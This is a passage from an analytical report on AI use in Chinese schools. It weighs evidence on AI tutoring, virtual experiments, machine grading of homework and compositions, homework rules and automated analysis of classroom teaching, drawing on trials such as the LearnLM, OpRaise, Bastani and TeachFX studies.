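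The Caochangjie Primary School group in Shijiazhuang, the capital of Hebei, gives AI a larger part. Its teachers built 24 agents for different subjects, which act as tutors, assessors, practice partners or guides. The school wants them to ask Socratic questions rather than give pupils direct answers. In a fifth-grade debate on *Jumping into the Water*, a Tolstoy story about a boy stranded high on a ship's mast, an AI system took the opposing side with a full set of arguments and evidence. All 55 pupils argued against it, and the teacher was free to follow their reasoning.

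Hebei Daily's *AI进课堂，带来哪些新变化* (2026) reports the school's own figures, in which participation rose from 38 to 92 percent and 98 percent of pupils could quote the text accurately to support a view. It isn't clear what the school counted as participation, or how 92 percent fits with a lesson in which everyone took part, unless the figure covers several lessons. There was also no comparison with a debate between pupils. Almost any debate gets more children talking than a lesson in which the teacher asks questions and a few pupils volunteer to answer, so the format may explain much of the rise.

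Qin and Yu (2025), in *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome*, tested an AI agent that leads nearly the whole lesson, lecturing and answering questions as it goes. They randomly assigned students to the agent, a human teacher, or a self-paced online course with a chatbot. Students with the agent felt more in control, finished sooner and interacted more with the system. Those who felt more in control also did better on the final test, but this is a correlation, and able students may feel in control and score well whoever teaches them. A single student who can stop a lecture at any moment is also in a very different position from a class of 50 that has to move on together.

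### What virtual experiments add

A virtual experiment replaces materials and apparatus with a simulation that pupils can change and run again. Specialist developers make some of these, and teachers have begun to make their own. In Xinhua's *China pioneers AI-driven education as world seeks new schooling models* (2026), an iFlytek executive cites two that teachers built on the company's platform: a 3D experiment for measuring the height of a bell tower and an interactive model of the Earth's spheres.

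*Learning from physical and virtual investigation* (2023) pooled 35 studies with 3,303 participants, each comparing a physical investigation with a virtual version under similar teaching. The average difference was g = −0.14 (95 percent confidence interval −0.33 to 0.06), where g is the gap between the two groups in standard deviations and a negative value favours the virtual version. Since the interval includes zero, neither version has a clear advantage. The two performed about equally in 26 of the 35 studies.

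Virtual investigations did better than physical ones in studies where touch gave no useful information (g = −0.30), but the two were about equal where it did (g = 0.09). Touch is useful, for example, when a child who wants to know why some objects sink faster holds a 10-gram cube and a 100-gram cube. Virtual investigations also worked better for adults than for children and adolescents, so the pupils covered by item 7 are not the group that gained most. The review measured only the understanding of concepts, and a pupil who understands titration may still be clumsy at it if they have never held a real burette.

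A newer review, *A meta-analysis of the impact of virtual experiments on students’ development* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), is more favourable. It combined 54 experimental and quasi-experimental studies and found a medium positive effect. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the earlier review compared virtual experiments strictly with physical ones, while the newer one assessed virtual experiments in teaching more broadly. A simulation will look better against a lesson with no experiment than against a well-equipped laboratory. The effect was larger when students had a question to investigate, and when they operated the experiment as well as watching it, which they can't do if the teacher alone runs the simulation on the blackboard.

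Results for college students are much like those in the earlier review. In *Virtual and hands-on laboratory environments in the chemistry classroom* (2026), 70 first-year students worked in both kinds of laboratory over four weeks, in a balanced order, and their overall performance was similar. The main reason to use virtual experiments in schools is therefore access. Pupils can study radioactivity safely or observe a simulated lunar eclipse during a lesson, and schools that can't afford the apparatus can still offer experiments. Schools that already have a good laboratory have less reason to replace it.

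### Live help for tutors and pupils

AI can also help the teacher during the lesson. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), an American study, was the first randomised trial of this in live tutoring. While a human tutor chats with a pupil, the system suggests strategies modelled on how experts think, and replies that the tutor can choose and edit. *Tutor CoPilot* reports that the quality of tutoring improved significantly, especially among less experienced tutors. *The Effortless Trap* (2026), which reviews AI techniques for learning, rates this kind of help as "solid" and puts its cost at 20 dollars per tutor a year.

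Text chat suits such a tool because the tutor has a few seconds to read a suggestion before replying, while a teacher talking to 50 children does not. The study leaves speech and vision to future work.

A British trial came closer to an ordinary school lesson. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools that use Eedi, an online mathematics platform. The platform randomly assigned pupils to receive either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor when they got the first question of a unit wrong. It then randomly assigned each tutoring session to a human or to LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted before the pupil saw it.

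| Help after a wrong answer | Corrected the mistake at the next try | Right on first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column matters most because pupils answered that question without help and on a new topic. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so the true difference could be zero or slightly negative. Its ten-point lead over hints is much more certain.

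These results reflect the combined work of LearnLM and the tutors supervising it. The tutors sent 74.4 percent of its 3,617 messages unchanged, and when they later reviewed the ones they had edited, they found only five factual errors. They intervened most often to adjust the pace, because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after a pupil had lost patience. One tutor described children who had the answer and wanted to move on. A Chinese school that gives 50 pupils a similar assistant will not have someone reading each message, and newer models may or may not be better at stopping their questions in time.

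### The lesson on folding a circle

In 2025, Zhang Weichun, deputy head of the schools committee of the China Association for Educational Technology, watched a ninth-grade lesson on folding a circle. Before explaining anything, the teacher gave students a few minutes to work out the path of a moving point on paper. Zhang told Yang that an AI animation at the beginning would have cut out the most important part of those minutes. He said the students' own ideas may have been worth more than the 20 minutes of explanation that followed.

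A simple problem of this type shows what he means. A student marks a point A on the edge of a paper disc, folds the disc along a straight line through A, and marks where the centre lands. The student then repeats this with different lines through A to find out where the centre can land. After four or five folds, the student may notice that the marks seem to lie on a curve, and then look for a reason. Folding doesn't change the distance from the centre to a point on the crease, and A is always on the crease. So every landing point is one radius away from A, and the curve is a circle around A. An animation draws that circle in three seconds, which gives the student the answer without any need to look for the reason.

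Zhang makes the same point about writing. If AI produces the first draft, pupils learn to change words and never ask what they most want to say. If they write first and AI then comments, they practise judging the advice. He concludes that the order of use makes the difference, not the tool. Yu Shengquan, a professor at Beijing Normal University, warned in Xinhua's report of a "cognitive short-circuit" if AI takes over tasks meant to develop children's thinking. The agencies seem to share the concern, since they ask in item 12 of the plan that students be guided in learning how to think. Item 7, however, does not specify what should come first in a lesson.

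### Does the order matter more than the tool?

Research on tutoring from before generative AI supports Zhang on the order. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites work on human tutors in which explanations helped most after a student got stuck. It also cites studies of "productive failure", which found that students can understand a concept more deeply if they struggle with a problem before being taught how to solve it. The benefit depends on how the teacher supports the struggle, and confusion that goes on too long turns into frustration or boredom. The folding lesson fits these conditions well because students struggled for a few minutes and then got an explanation.

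*Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026) tested whether it matters when students can use generative AI. In the study, 105 students in higher education worked on understanding a text. One group could use AI whenever they liked, one could not use it, and a third could use it only when a program opened access. The researchers had trained the program by rewarding choices that theories of learning favour, including letting students struggle somewhat before getting help. Students with timed access did better on the final test than those with unlimited access, and judged their own performance more accurately.

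The comparison with students who had no AI gives weaker support for using AI in class. Rotter and colleagues report that timed access may have reduced errors and time on the task, but this comes from exploratory comparisons, and they don't claim a clear gain in learning over having no AI. The program also didn't follow a fixed rule of paper first, AI second. Earlier work they cite compared fixed early, late and continuous access, and found that the effect depended on how much time people had. This matters in a 40-minute lesson, where a teacher may not have time both to let students struggle with a problem and to explain it properly.

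In *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026), 49 percent of the students surveyed said it made a big difference whether they consulted AI before, during or after group work, and another 41 percent said it sometimes mattered. Their courses already put human reasoning first, so they may partly have been repeating what they had been taught. The survey also measured students' opinions rather than their learning.

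Zhang's claim that the difference does not lie in the tool is harder to defend. In the British trial, pupils got either a prewritten hint or tutoring just after a wrong answer, and those helped by LearnLM did ten points better on the next topic than those who got hints. Because the help came at the same point for both groups, the gain came from the tool, a chat that asked pupils to explain their mistakes instead of a sentence on a screen. Order and tool both matter, but these studies don't show which matters more because none varied both. A school could do this with the folding lesson by giving some classes the animation first and others the paper first, with either a ready-made animation or one that pupils have to operate, and testing everyone a week later on a new problem.

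AI should sometimes go first. In the Shijiazhuang debate, the AI system put forward arguments that pupils had to answer, with no obvious harm to their thinking. They still had to work out their replies, whereas the animated circle would have shown them the solution. A useful rule for teachers might be to identify what pupils are meant to work out in the lesson and keep AI from showing it too early.

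Leaving the timing to pupils doesn't solve the problem either. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) cites a review that found students often fail to ask for help when they need it, or keep requesting hints until the answer appears. So someone has to plan the order, and in a class of 50 that will usually be the teacher. Before the board cuts the cube in the Zhengzhou lesson, pupils could spend two minutes sketching the face they expect to see.

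## After class: homework, grading and tutoring

Homework management (作业管理) is everything a school does with homework, from choosing the tasks to helping pupils with their mistakes. 河南省教育厅's *关于印发义务教育阶段15个学科作业设计与实施指导意见的通知* (2022), a notice to schools in Henan, lists the stages as source, design, setting, marking, analysis, feedback and tutoring. AI tools can help at every stage, for instance by writing easier and harder versions of an exercise. But most accounts from Chinese schools are about marking, which is a daily task.

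The plan treats examination marking separately. This makes sense because a teacher can correct a wrong homework mark the next day, while a wrong examination mark may stay on a pupil's record. In practice, one machine may do both jobs. 人民日报海外版 reported that exhibitors at the November trade fair in Changsha offered a single device for daily homework, exercises, unit tests and examinations. A school that buys it for homework has to decide for itself which uses need stricter checks.

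### From the scanner to the class report

That device is a grading machine (智能批阅机), which marks homework written on paper, so pupils don't need tablets. Staff at the fair said it could mark a whole class's homework in five minutes at best. To see how it does this, suppose a pupil has to add 3/4 and 1/8 and correctly writes 7/8.

The machine scans the sheet, identifies the pupil and finds the space for each answer. A crooked page, faint pencil or an answer that runs into the margin can cause trouble at this stage. Software then converts the handwriting to text. It may read a hurried 7 as a 1, or include a crossed-out number along with its replacement.

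The software then checks whether the answer is right, either by comparing the text with an answer key or by having a large model solve the problem and comparing the results. An answer key fails when a pupil gives a correct answer in a form nobody entered, such as 14/16 or 0.875. A large model handles unexpected forms better but may get a hard problem wrong. With either method, the teacher has to specify whether she wants the fraction in its lowest terms.

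If the answer is wrong, the software also labels the type of error. A pupil who writes 4/12 has most likely added the numerators and denominators separately, which a teacher would want to know. But the label is a guess about the pupil's thinking, and a pupil who copied 4/12 from a neighbour gets the same label.

The machine then prints the marks on the original sheet and compiles the results into a class report. China Education Daily's *新学期，教师办公室里多了一台AI新装备* (2026) describes how teachers use the report. Li Jian, who teaches mathematics at Beijing No. 12 Secondary School, uses it to call on students who got a question wrong. At a secondary school in Wuhan, seventh-grade English teachers put vocabulary dictations and exercises through the machine every day and adjust their shared teaching to address common errors. A mathematics teacher in Shenzhen says the machine saves more than an hour and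 a half a day.

A mistake in an early step affects all the later ones. If the software reads a correct answer of 7/8 as 1/8, it marks the answer wrong, labels it with a type of error the pupil didn't make, and adds that error to the list of the class's weak points. The teacher could spot the misreading on the pupil's sheet, but not in the report.

### Answers, working and sentences

Closed questions, such as dictated words, multiple choice and simple sums, have answers that someone can write down in advance. Most grading errors on them probably come from misread handwriting or an incomplete answer key.

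In a multi-step solution, the marker also has to follow the working. Take the equation 3(x − 2) = 12, where x is 6. One pupil writes 3x − 2 = 12 and gets 14/3. Another writes 3x − 6 = 12 and 3x = 18, but then writes x = 9. A machine that checks only the last line just marks both wrong. But the first pupil can't multiply out a bracket, while the second can and has only divided wrongly. A teacher who gives marks for working would give the second pupil more, and would explain brackets again only to the first.

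Large models can follow working like this if the software has read every line correctly. Even one missed minus sign can make a correct solution look wrong.

Correctly labelling an error doesn't show what caused it. A pupil who gets the same type of question wrong for a week may not have understood it, or she may be sleeping badly. China Education Daily leaves that judgement to teachers, who see the pupil in person as well as her written work.

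English teachers at Putian No. 2 Experimental Primary School, in Fujian, share the grading of short pieces of writing with AI, which they call two-track grading (双轨智批). The AI finds basic spelling and grammar errors, and the teacher adds a handwritten comment. One pupil wrote, "I want build a robot that can help my grandma water the flowers." The AI marked the grammar error and suggested a correction. Her teacher wrote that her grandmother would surely be proud of her, and that if she added "to" next time, both the sentence and the kind thought would earn full marks.

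The teacher's comment includes the correction, so the machine added very little for this one sentence. It is more useful for a whole stack of sheets, because it finds the missing words and the teacher can read for what the children mean. But she still has to read every page, so the school saves less time than one that returns the sheets without a teacher reading them.

### What a 2 percent error rate means for a class

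As a hypothetical example, suppose 45 pupils each answer 20 closed questions, and the machine marks 2 percent of the answers wrongly. That is 18 wrong marks out of 900. If the errors fall at random, the chance that all 20 of a pupil's answers are marked correctly is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67 percent. About 30 pupils would therefore get a correctly marked sheet back, and about 15 would get at least one wrong mark.

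How many of the 18 the teacher catches depends on which answers she checks. Assume that pupils answer 80 percent of the questions correctly and that the machine errs equally often on right and wrong answers. Assume also that the machine flags a tenth of all answers as uncertain, that these include two-thirds of its errors, and that the teacher takes three seconds per answer and notices every wrong mark she sees.

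| What the teacher checks | Answers to look at | Wrong marks caught | Wrong marks left | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 18 | none |
| Answers the machine flags | 90 | 12 | 6 | 4.5 minutes |
| Answers with a cross | about 191 | about 14 | about 4 | 9.5 minutes |
| Every answer | 900 | 18 | 0 | 45 minutes |

Checking every answer takes ten times as long as checking only the flagged ones and finds six more errors. In practice it would find fewer than six, because attention slips when 98 of every 100 marks are right. Flags help only if they pick out the answers the machine is likely to get wrong. An answer in clear handwriting that the machine misreads with high confidence will not be flagged.

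Most answers are correct, so most marking errors are crosses that should have been ticks. Checking the crosses catches these, and pupils will also complain about them. The other four errors are ticks on wrong answers. Pupils are unlikely to report these errors, which leave them believing something false.

Random errors affect the class report much less than the individual sheets. If 36 of the 45 pupils answer a question correctly, the machine will on average count about 35.5. A teacher can safely plan tomorrow's lesson from that count. A wrong entry in the answer key affects all 45 pupils at once, but it is easy to notice because the whole class appears to have failed the question.

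### Compositions in Zhejiang

Essays are marked against criteria rather than an answer key, and schools in Zhejiang province have tried several ways of doing this with AI. Shengli Primary School in Hangzhou introduced a marking system in 2024, first for the fifth grade and then for the third to sixth. *AI批改作文靠谱吗？* (2026), a report by the Zhejiang news outlet 潮新闻, describes how teachers use it about once a fortnight. The teacher creates a task, scans the class's compositions and receives a full class report within 20 minutes. The system marks miswritten characters, good phrases and suggested changes in colour, and gives each pupil an overall evaluation.

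Teachers then recheck every composition and change grades and comments where they disagree. Huang Jiajia, who teaches Chinese there, gave an example. A pupil wrote that a "bright, bright" glow shone on something dim until it hurt. The system suggested replacing the repetition with a tidier phrase about dazzling bright light. Huang found the child's deliberate repetition more interesting, so she deleted the suggestion and adjusted the mark by hand.

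At Junru Primary School in Jiaxing, which started using AI marking this spring, the problem is more with the comments. Yu Xiaoqian, who leads the Chinese-language teachers, found them formulaic. Her sixth-graders tolerated them last term, but her current fourth-graders find them dull and don't much want to read them. The school still requires every Chinese-language teacher to use AI marking at least once per class this term, and many who tried it now use it more often.

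Yijin Primary School, in Hangzhou's Lin'an district, tried a paid marking tool last year and decided not to buy it. Its teachers still use free general-purpose models. Qiu Yunxia, who leads Chinese teaching there, told 潮新闻 that the result depended on the teacher's instructions, not on the tool. For a unit on showing emotion through action, she has AI check for at least three descriptions of actions instead of asking it to judge whether feelings are "sincere".

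The software can detect what her instruction asks for, but pupils can supply it without feeling anything, and a child may soon learn that three actions earn the mark. A teacher who also reads the composition can tell whether a trembling hand belongs in the story or was added to reach three. Teachers in Zhejiang say AI marking saves them time but doesn't reduce the thinking involved, since they now do more of it before they mark.

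In a report on schools in Xiamen, on the Fujian coast, 梁 (2026) describes some fifth-grade classes at Bindong Primary School where an AI agent marks compositions under detailed rules from the teachers. Pupils revise from the printed comments, and teachers then go over all the work again. Pupils can use the advice sooner than in Hangzhou, but a child might follow a bad suggestion before any adult has seen it. If Huang's class had worked this way, her pupil could have removed the repetition before Huang read it.

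### Thirty-seven or twenty-eight

Chen Li's child, a third-grader in Changsha, wrote a composition about a grandmother's vegetable garden in the countryside. The teacher gave it 37 points out of 40. When the family tried an AI marking system, the system gave it 28 and described the language as plain, the rhetoric as lacking and the logic as loose. The child asked whether it had been wrong to write from the heart.

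The magazine article *同一篇作文不同平台分差超20分，AI批改作文标准在哪儿* (电脑报少年派, 2026) opens with the case. One essay isn't enough to tell which mark was fairer, because the teacher may have been generous. But the comment shows the system's criteria, and a third-grader who followed it would probably add similes to the description of the vegetables.

The same article describes a test from People's Daily Online's *AI批改作文，什么评分标准？* (2026), an investigation published two days earlier, on 8 July. Reporters gave six popular marking products 18 compositions by pupils in grades three to eight. The highest and lowest marks for the same composition generally differed by 8 to 15 points, and in some cases by more than 20. A single product's marks for an unchanged composition could also differ by up to 10 points between morning and afternoon. The companies gave the reporters no clear answer about their criteria.

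The test clearly shows that the products don't share a grading standard, but it is harder to judge how serious the gaps are. 电脑报少年派 gives no maximum mark for the test, and a gap of 15 points out of 40 would be far worse than 15 out of 100. Comparing six products also widens the gap between the highest and lowest marks. If marks follow a bell curve, that gap is on average about 2.2 times as large for six products as for two, so 8 to 15 points among six means roughly 4 to 7 between any two. Six teachers would also have given different marks, but the article has no figures for them.

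A teacher at Zijingang Primary School in Hangzhou compared her own marks for 45 compositions with the AI's and found 20 similar, 10 slightly different and 15 very different. The AI gave one composition a single point because it was too short. Teachers found this cold, since they would have given a basic mark and then helped the child individually.

Research on older students reaches similar conclusions about what AI marks well. *Generative artificial intelligence for automated writing evaluation*, a systematic review, found generative AI useful for grammar and for marking against set criteria, but inconsistent on creativity and argument. *高校英语写作应用AIGC自动评价实效性的对比研究*, by 韩, 毛 and 凌, compared marks for English writing at a Chinese university from teachers, ChatGPT and Pigai (批改网), an older automatic marking service. ChatGPT's marks correlated significantly with the teachers' and with Pigai's.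 Correlation doesn't show that the marks were the same, because a marker who gives every student ten points fewer than the teacher still correlates perfectly with the teacher. Students trusted the teacher's evaluation most, then ChatGPT's, then Pigai's.

### OpRaise and the pull to the middle

A much more thorough comparison comes from Britain. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a project led by the Cambridge psychologist Deborah Talmi, collected 761 psychology essays from 125 undergraduates at three universities. The essays had received official marks between 2022 and 2025. Three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, marked them again on the same 0–100 scale.

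To give the models a good chance of marking well, the researchers tried 27 versions of the instructions for each model, with and without detailed criteria, information on the usual spread of marks and a request to reason before marking. They chose the version that did best on a fifth of the essays and used it for all of them. They then combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

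| University | Same degree band as the human mark | Average difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 |

British universities sort marks into five bands, from first class to fail, and most bands are ten points wide. OpRaise's summary rounds the range of agreement between AI and human marks to 35–65 percent, while the funder's page, ai@cam's *AI in University Assessment*, gives 35–63. Human markers often agree only moderately on essays too. At Cambridge, agreement between AI and human marks was close to what one would expect between two people, but it was lower at the other two universities.

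All three models systematically marked too close to the middle. On average, they gave an essay that a human had marked at 75 several points less, and one marked at 50 several points more. Instructing the models to avoid this did not fix it, and neither did combining them, since they shared the same bias. Talmi said in a statement released by ai@cam (2026) that relying heavily on such marks would underestimate brilliance. In a school, it would also hide the pupils who most need help, because a weak composition would get a nearly average mark.

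The models also gave slightly higher marks to longer essays with more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences, features that had almost no bearing on the human marks. This fits the Changsha comment about plain language, though a single comment could have many causes.

OpRaise reports that when 100 essays were marked again over five days, Claude gave the identical mark in 98 percent of cases, Gemini in 99 percent and GPT-5.4 in 84 percent. This seems to contradict the test of Chinese products, which found swings of up to 10 points. But OpRaise used fixed versions of the models, with the same instructions and the randomness setting at zero. A commercial app may change any of these without telling its users, and a second photograph of a handwritten page may produce a slightly different text. Schools therefore probably don't have to accept such swings, and a buyer could ask for a product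 that gives the same essay the same mark.

Consistent marks can still be wrong. The three models' marks agreed more with each other than with the human markers' marks, so a school that tests one AI product against another may find that they agree but learn little about how accurate either is. It needs to compare them with its own teachers' marks.

The percentages don't carry over to Chinese schoolchildren. A 400-character composition about a garden differs from a psychology essay in language, length and purpose, and agreement varied widely even among three British departments of the same subject. The pull toward middle marks is more likely to carry over, since it appeared in every model at every university, but its size could differ. Newer models may do better in both respects. OpRaise advises each institution to test the exact system it plans to use on its own students' work. A primary school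 could start with one class's compositions, as at Zijingang.

### Who has to mark what the teacher sets

China's education ministry had rules on marking before any of these tools reached schools. *中小学校作业管理检查标准*, a school inspection sheet from Beijing's education commission, sets out the ministry's April 2021 notice on homework in the nine compulsory school years. Teachers must mark all the homework they set (全批全改) and may not require pupils to mark their own, and schools may not ask parents to mark it. The notice also limits written homework to an average of 60 minutes a day from the third grade to the end of primary school and 90 minutes in lower secondary school, and bans written homework at home in the first two grades.

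The rule matters to teachers' careers. Zou (2021), in *Managing homework priority for ministry*, reported that schools were to include homework design, grading and feedback in their evaluations of teachers. The rule also helps explain the appeal of grading machines, since a teacher who sets one exercise a day for two classes of 45 has 90 sheets to mark each day, even if she learns nothing new from the last 60.

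Whether AI grading satisfies the rule depends on how one reads it. In the notice, the ministry encouraged the use of information technology for "analysis and diagnosis" of homework (分析诊断), not for marking, which it assigned to teachers. On a strict reading, machine marking doesn't count until a teacher has looked at it. On a looser reading, the rule is meant to ensure that all homework is marked and that schools don't push the job onto pupils or parents, so a machine that marks every sheet would satisfy it. Shanghai's education commission, explaining its own 2025 homework rules, uses a phrase that suits the looser reading, 凡布置必批改, "whatever is set must be marked".

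The 2026 plan is some evidence that the 2021 notice allows intelligent marking, because the ministry would hardly call for spreading the practice if it considered it a breach of its own notice. But item 7 doesn't amend or mention the 2021 rule. The Hangzhou routine, in which the teacher rechecks every composition and can change the result, satisfies even the strict reading. That reading rules out returning sheets that no teacher has seen, which also leaves nobody responsible for meeting the notice's further requirement that marking be correct and comments appropriate.

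Checking only flagged answers seems defensible for closed questions if the teacher has set the answer key and reads the class report, because she has then decided what counts as right for every pupil. It isn't enough for essays. The ministry's guide to teachers' use of generative AI, as 电脑报少年派 quotes it, forbids using automatic marks for compositions, artwork and open-ended homework directly as a pupil's final evaluation. This rule still allows AI comments on a draft.

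An inspector would have trouble telling whether a teacher had checked machine-marked homework. Beijing's sheet covers whether teachers have marked all homework and whether pupils have had to mark their own, and machine-printed ticks would pass the first test at a glance either way. Handwritten comments like those in Putian are better evidence that somebody read the work.

### Answers and hints

The agencies also want AI to answer questions and tutor. If a pupil is stuck on 3(x − 2) = 12, an AI tutor can reply with the answer (x = 6), a full solution, or a question about what the 3 in front of the bracket multiplies. Each reply gets the exercise done, but only the last leaves the difficult step to the pupil.

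Bastani and colleagues tested this difference in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. During mathematics practice, some classes used a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would give answers. Others used a version told to give hints but not the answer, and a third group had only books and notes. Students with the answer-giving version did 48 percent better in practice than those without AI, and students with the hint-giving version did 127 percent better. All of them then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had practiced without AI, those who had used the answer-giving version scored 17 percent lower, and those who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same.

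The hint-giving version also had the correct solutions and notes on common mistakes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hints. That version prevented the harm, but students who used it did no better in the exam than students with books and notes, despite doing much better in practice. The results of the supervised chats in the British LearnLM trial were more encouraging, perhaps because a tutor can try a different question if the first one doesn't help.

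Pupils also need hints they can use. Yu, the teacher in Jiaxing, said that when AI tells children to write in more detail about how their mother looked after them, they add that she gave them medicine or carried them to hospital. They don't think to describe her movements or her face until a teacher shows them an example. A model answer for a different scene would teach these pupils more than a second hint, because they don't yet know what "detail" means.

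Schools have begun to use software settings to limit how AI helps with homework. Bindong in Xiamen switched off the functions that polish or expand compositions, so its AI can only give advice. Under Shanghai's 2025 rules, schools are to guard against homework being copied or ghost-written, and against pupils simply looking up answers with technology. The city also wants pupils to learn the reason for each mistake, not just copy out the correction. But schools control only their own software, so a pupil can still get a general chatbot on a parent's phone to write the composition.

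Ready answers also make machine grading less reliable. In the Turkish experiment, a teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought the students with ready answers were well ahead. When pupils do homework that way, the machine marks their answers correct, and the class report shows that they have mastered multiplying out brackets even if they haven't. Under item 7, the next lesson plan starts from that report. A teacher can guard against this by setting two similar equations on paper at the start of the lesson, with phones left at home.

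## Analysing how teachers teach

In the last sentence of item 7, the agencies call for classroom behaviour analysis, which means recording a lesson and using software to measure what the teacher and pupils do in it. In the 1960s, the American researcher Ned Flanders had observers do this by hand. About every three seconds, they wrote down a code for the kind of talk they heard, or 800 codes for a 40-minute lesson. Few schools could afford that for more than a handful of lessons. *AI-Driven Analytics of Team-Teaching Talk* (2026) cites the cost of transcribing and coding by hand as a reason for the move to AI.

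### From a recording to a report

The American company TeachFX offers a typical system. The teacher records the lesson on a phone, and software transcribes it and separates the teacher's voice from the pupils'. A classifier, a model trained on hand-labelled examples, then sorts the teacher's sentences into categories.

For a trial in Utah, Demszky, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to find "focusing questions", which press pupils to explain their thinking (*Automated Feedback Improves Teachers' Questioning Quality in Brick-and-Mortar Classrooms*). "What do you mean by the angle of the line?" counts, but "What is the slope of this line?" doesn't, because it leads to one expected answer. The program counts focusing questions, measures how long the teacher and pupils each spoke, and sends the teacher a report within a day, with links to the moments it marked.

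Other systems use video. 刘, 邵 and 董 (2025), in *基于MMAction2模型的体育课堂教学行为评价系统设计与应用*, built one for physical education, where a transcript would miss most of the lesson. It correctly identified 92 percent of teaching behaviours in basketball lessons. Some systems do more than count what happens in a lesson, and *ClassMind* (2025) cites one that scores the quality of teaching from transcripts.

In an invented example, a teacher speaks for 24 minutes of a 40-minute lesson, pupils speak for 8, and nobody speaks for the other 8. The teacher asks 50 questions, of which 10 are open, meaning they have more than one good answer. The classifier correctly labels 8 of the 10 open questions but also labels 4 of the 40 closed ones as open.

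| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's share of all speaking time | 24 of 32 minutes | 75% |
| Teacher's share of the whole lesson | 24 of 40 minutes | 60% |
| Open questions she really asked | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| Open questions in the report | 12 of 50 | 24% |

The 75 and 60 percent figures describe the same lesson, so two teachers whose schools use different formulas can't compare their figures. The report's count of open questions is nearly right because the open questions it misses partly offset the closed questions it marks as open. But a teacher who clicks through the 12 marked moments to learn from them will find that four are closed questions.

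Noise makes the earlier steps unreliable too. In the Utah lessons, the software transcribed only 41 percent of pupils' speech on average, so any count of pupils' reasoning missed much of what they said.

### What the numbers leave out

An open question counts once whether a pupil thinks for ten seconds and then argues with a classmate, or the teacher answers it herself before anyone raises a hand. Measuring how long the teacher waits would separate these cases, but wouldn't show whether the pupil's argument made sense.

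Silence is harder to interpret. In the ninth-grade lesson on folding a circle, the most valuable minutes may have been when students worked on paper. Software that measures only speaking time would leave those minutes out and show the lesson as mostly the teacher's explanation afterwards.

At a meeting in Guangzhou in November, Hu Xiaoyong, who helps run an institute for AI in education at South China Normal University, described his comparison of classroom data. It found that rural teachers lectured more and aimed their teaching at specific needs, while urban teachers' lessons centred more on the students. According to 何 (2026), in *从“评判给分”到“叙事倾听”*, Hu said nobody could rank one approach above the other without considering the school's conditions, its pupils and the teacher's reasons. *AI-Driven Analytics of Team-Teaching Talk* also notes that teachers' talk varies with their experience,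 the class and the task. A fair comparison therefore needs similar lessons with similar classes, which a small school may not have.

### Three readers for one report

A lesson report can go to the teacher alone, to colleagues who study it with her, or to managers who appraise her. The agencies don't say which they intend. The ministry's guide to generative AI lists analysing lesson recordings under teachers' own reflection, and lists joint teaching research separately. It doesn't list appraising teachers, but its entry on school administration includes support for "quality evaluation" (质量评估), a term broad enough to include appraisal.

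The argument for private feedback starts from the claim that teachers improve when they get specific comments on their own lessons, which many rarely do. According to a figure cited by Demszky, Liu and colleagues, about 40 percent of American schools give teachers access to an instructional coach. The shortage is probably smaller in China, where teachers regularly study lessons together, but a colleague who visits twice a term can't see whether a habit changes from week to week. Software can comment on every lesson at little cost.

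The software also has to be accurate enough to help. When teachers use it privately, it can be less accurate and still help, because they were in the room and can ignore its mistakes. *人工智能助推教师专业发展的若干思考* (王 and 汪, 2022) treats AI data as a basis for reflection but warns teachers against trusting a system's judgement blindly. Trials have tested the last two claims, that teachers act on the feedback and that pupils benefit.

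Teachers can use AI to reflect privately on their teaching without recording a lesson. Xiang Lu, a history teacher in Chengdu, discusses her lesson plans with an AI system. For one lesson, she had planned to survey pupils on why they didn't sing at the flag-raising ceremony. The system replied that she was using data to judge her pupils. China Youth Daily's *课堂上，教师如何与AI“搭档”* (2026) reports that she immediately changed the plan so that pupils would think about what the songs meant.

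Hu proposes a method for shared study that he calls 问课, roughly "questioning the lesson". The teacher writes down her reflections, discusses them with colleagues, who ask why she taught as she did, and then decides on a next step. AI may gather and sort the evidence, but the teachers interpret it. More than 130 institutions in 18 provinces have joined the network that uses this method. 何 gives these figures but does not report whether the network has affected teaching.

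Shared study fits well with Chinese teaching research, but it can also become appraisal, because the colleagues taking part may include a department head who has a say in promotions.

### What trials of automated feedback found

Early evidence came from small studies and online teaching. *Using Transformers to Provide Teachers with Personalized Feedback on their Classroom Discourse* (2021) introduced TalkMoves, a system that reports how mathematics teachers lead discussions. A later study followed 21 participants for two years and found they used more of the recommended discussion moves, but it compared their teaching only with their own earlier teaching.

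Two randomised trials tested whether feedback led instructors to build more often on what students said. Instructors given feedback did so 13 percent more often in a large online computer science course and 10 percent more often in one-to-one online mentoring, where they also talked 5 percent less.

The Utah trial, published in 2025, was the first randomised test in ordinary classrooms. The researchers randomly assigned 523 mathematics and science teachers and analysed the 224 who recorded enough usable lessons. Everyone received TeachFX's usual report, and half also received feedback on focusing questions. Teachers with this feedback asked 4.6 more of these questions an hour, 20 percent more than the comparison group's 22.6. But their pupils didn't talk or reason measurably more, and the teachers didn't build more on pupils' ideas.

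Similar numbers dropped out of both groups, so the comparison is still fair, but the result applies only to teachers willing to keep recording. Those teachers opened between 53 and 65 percent of the feedback emails, depending on the week, and fewer viewed the detailed page. In interviews, 12 of 13 teachers said that errors in the transcripts discouraged them.

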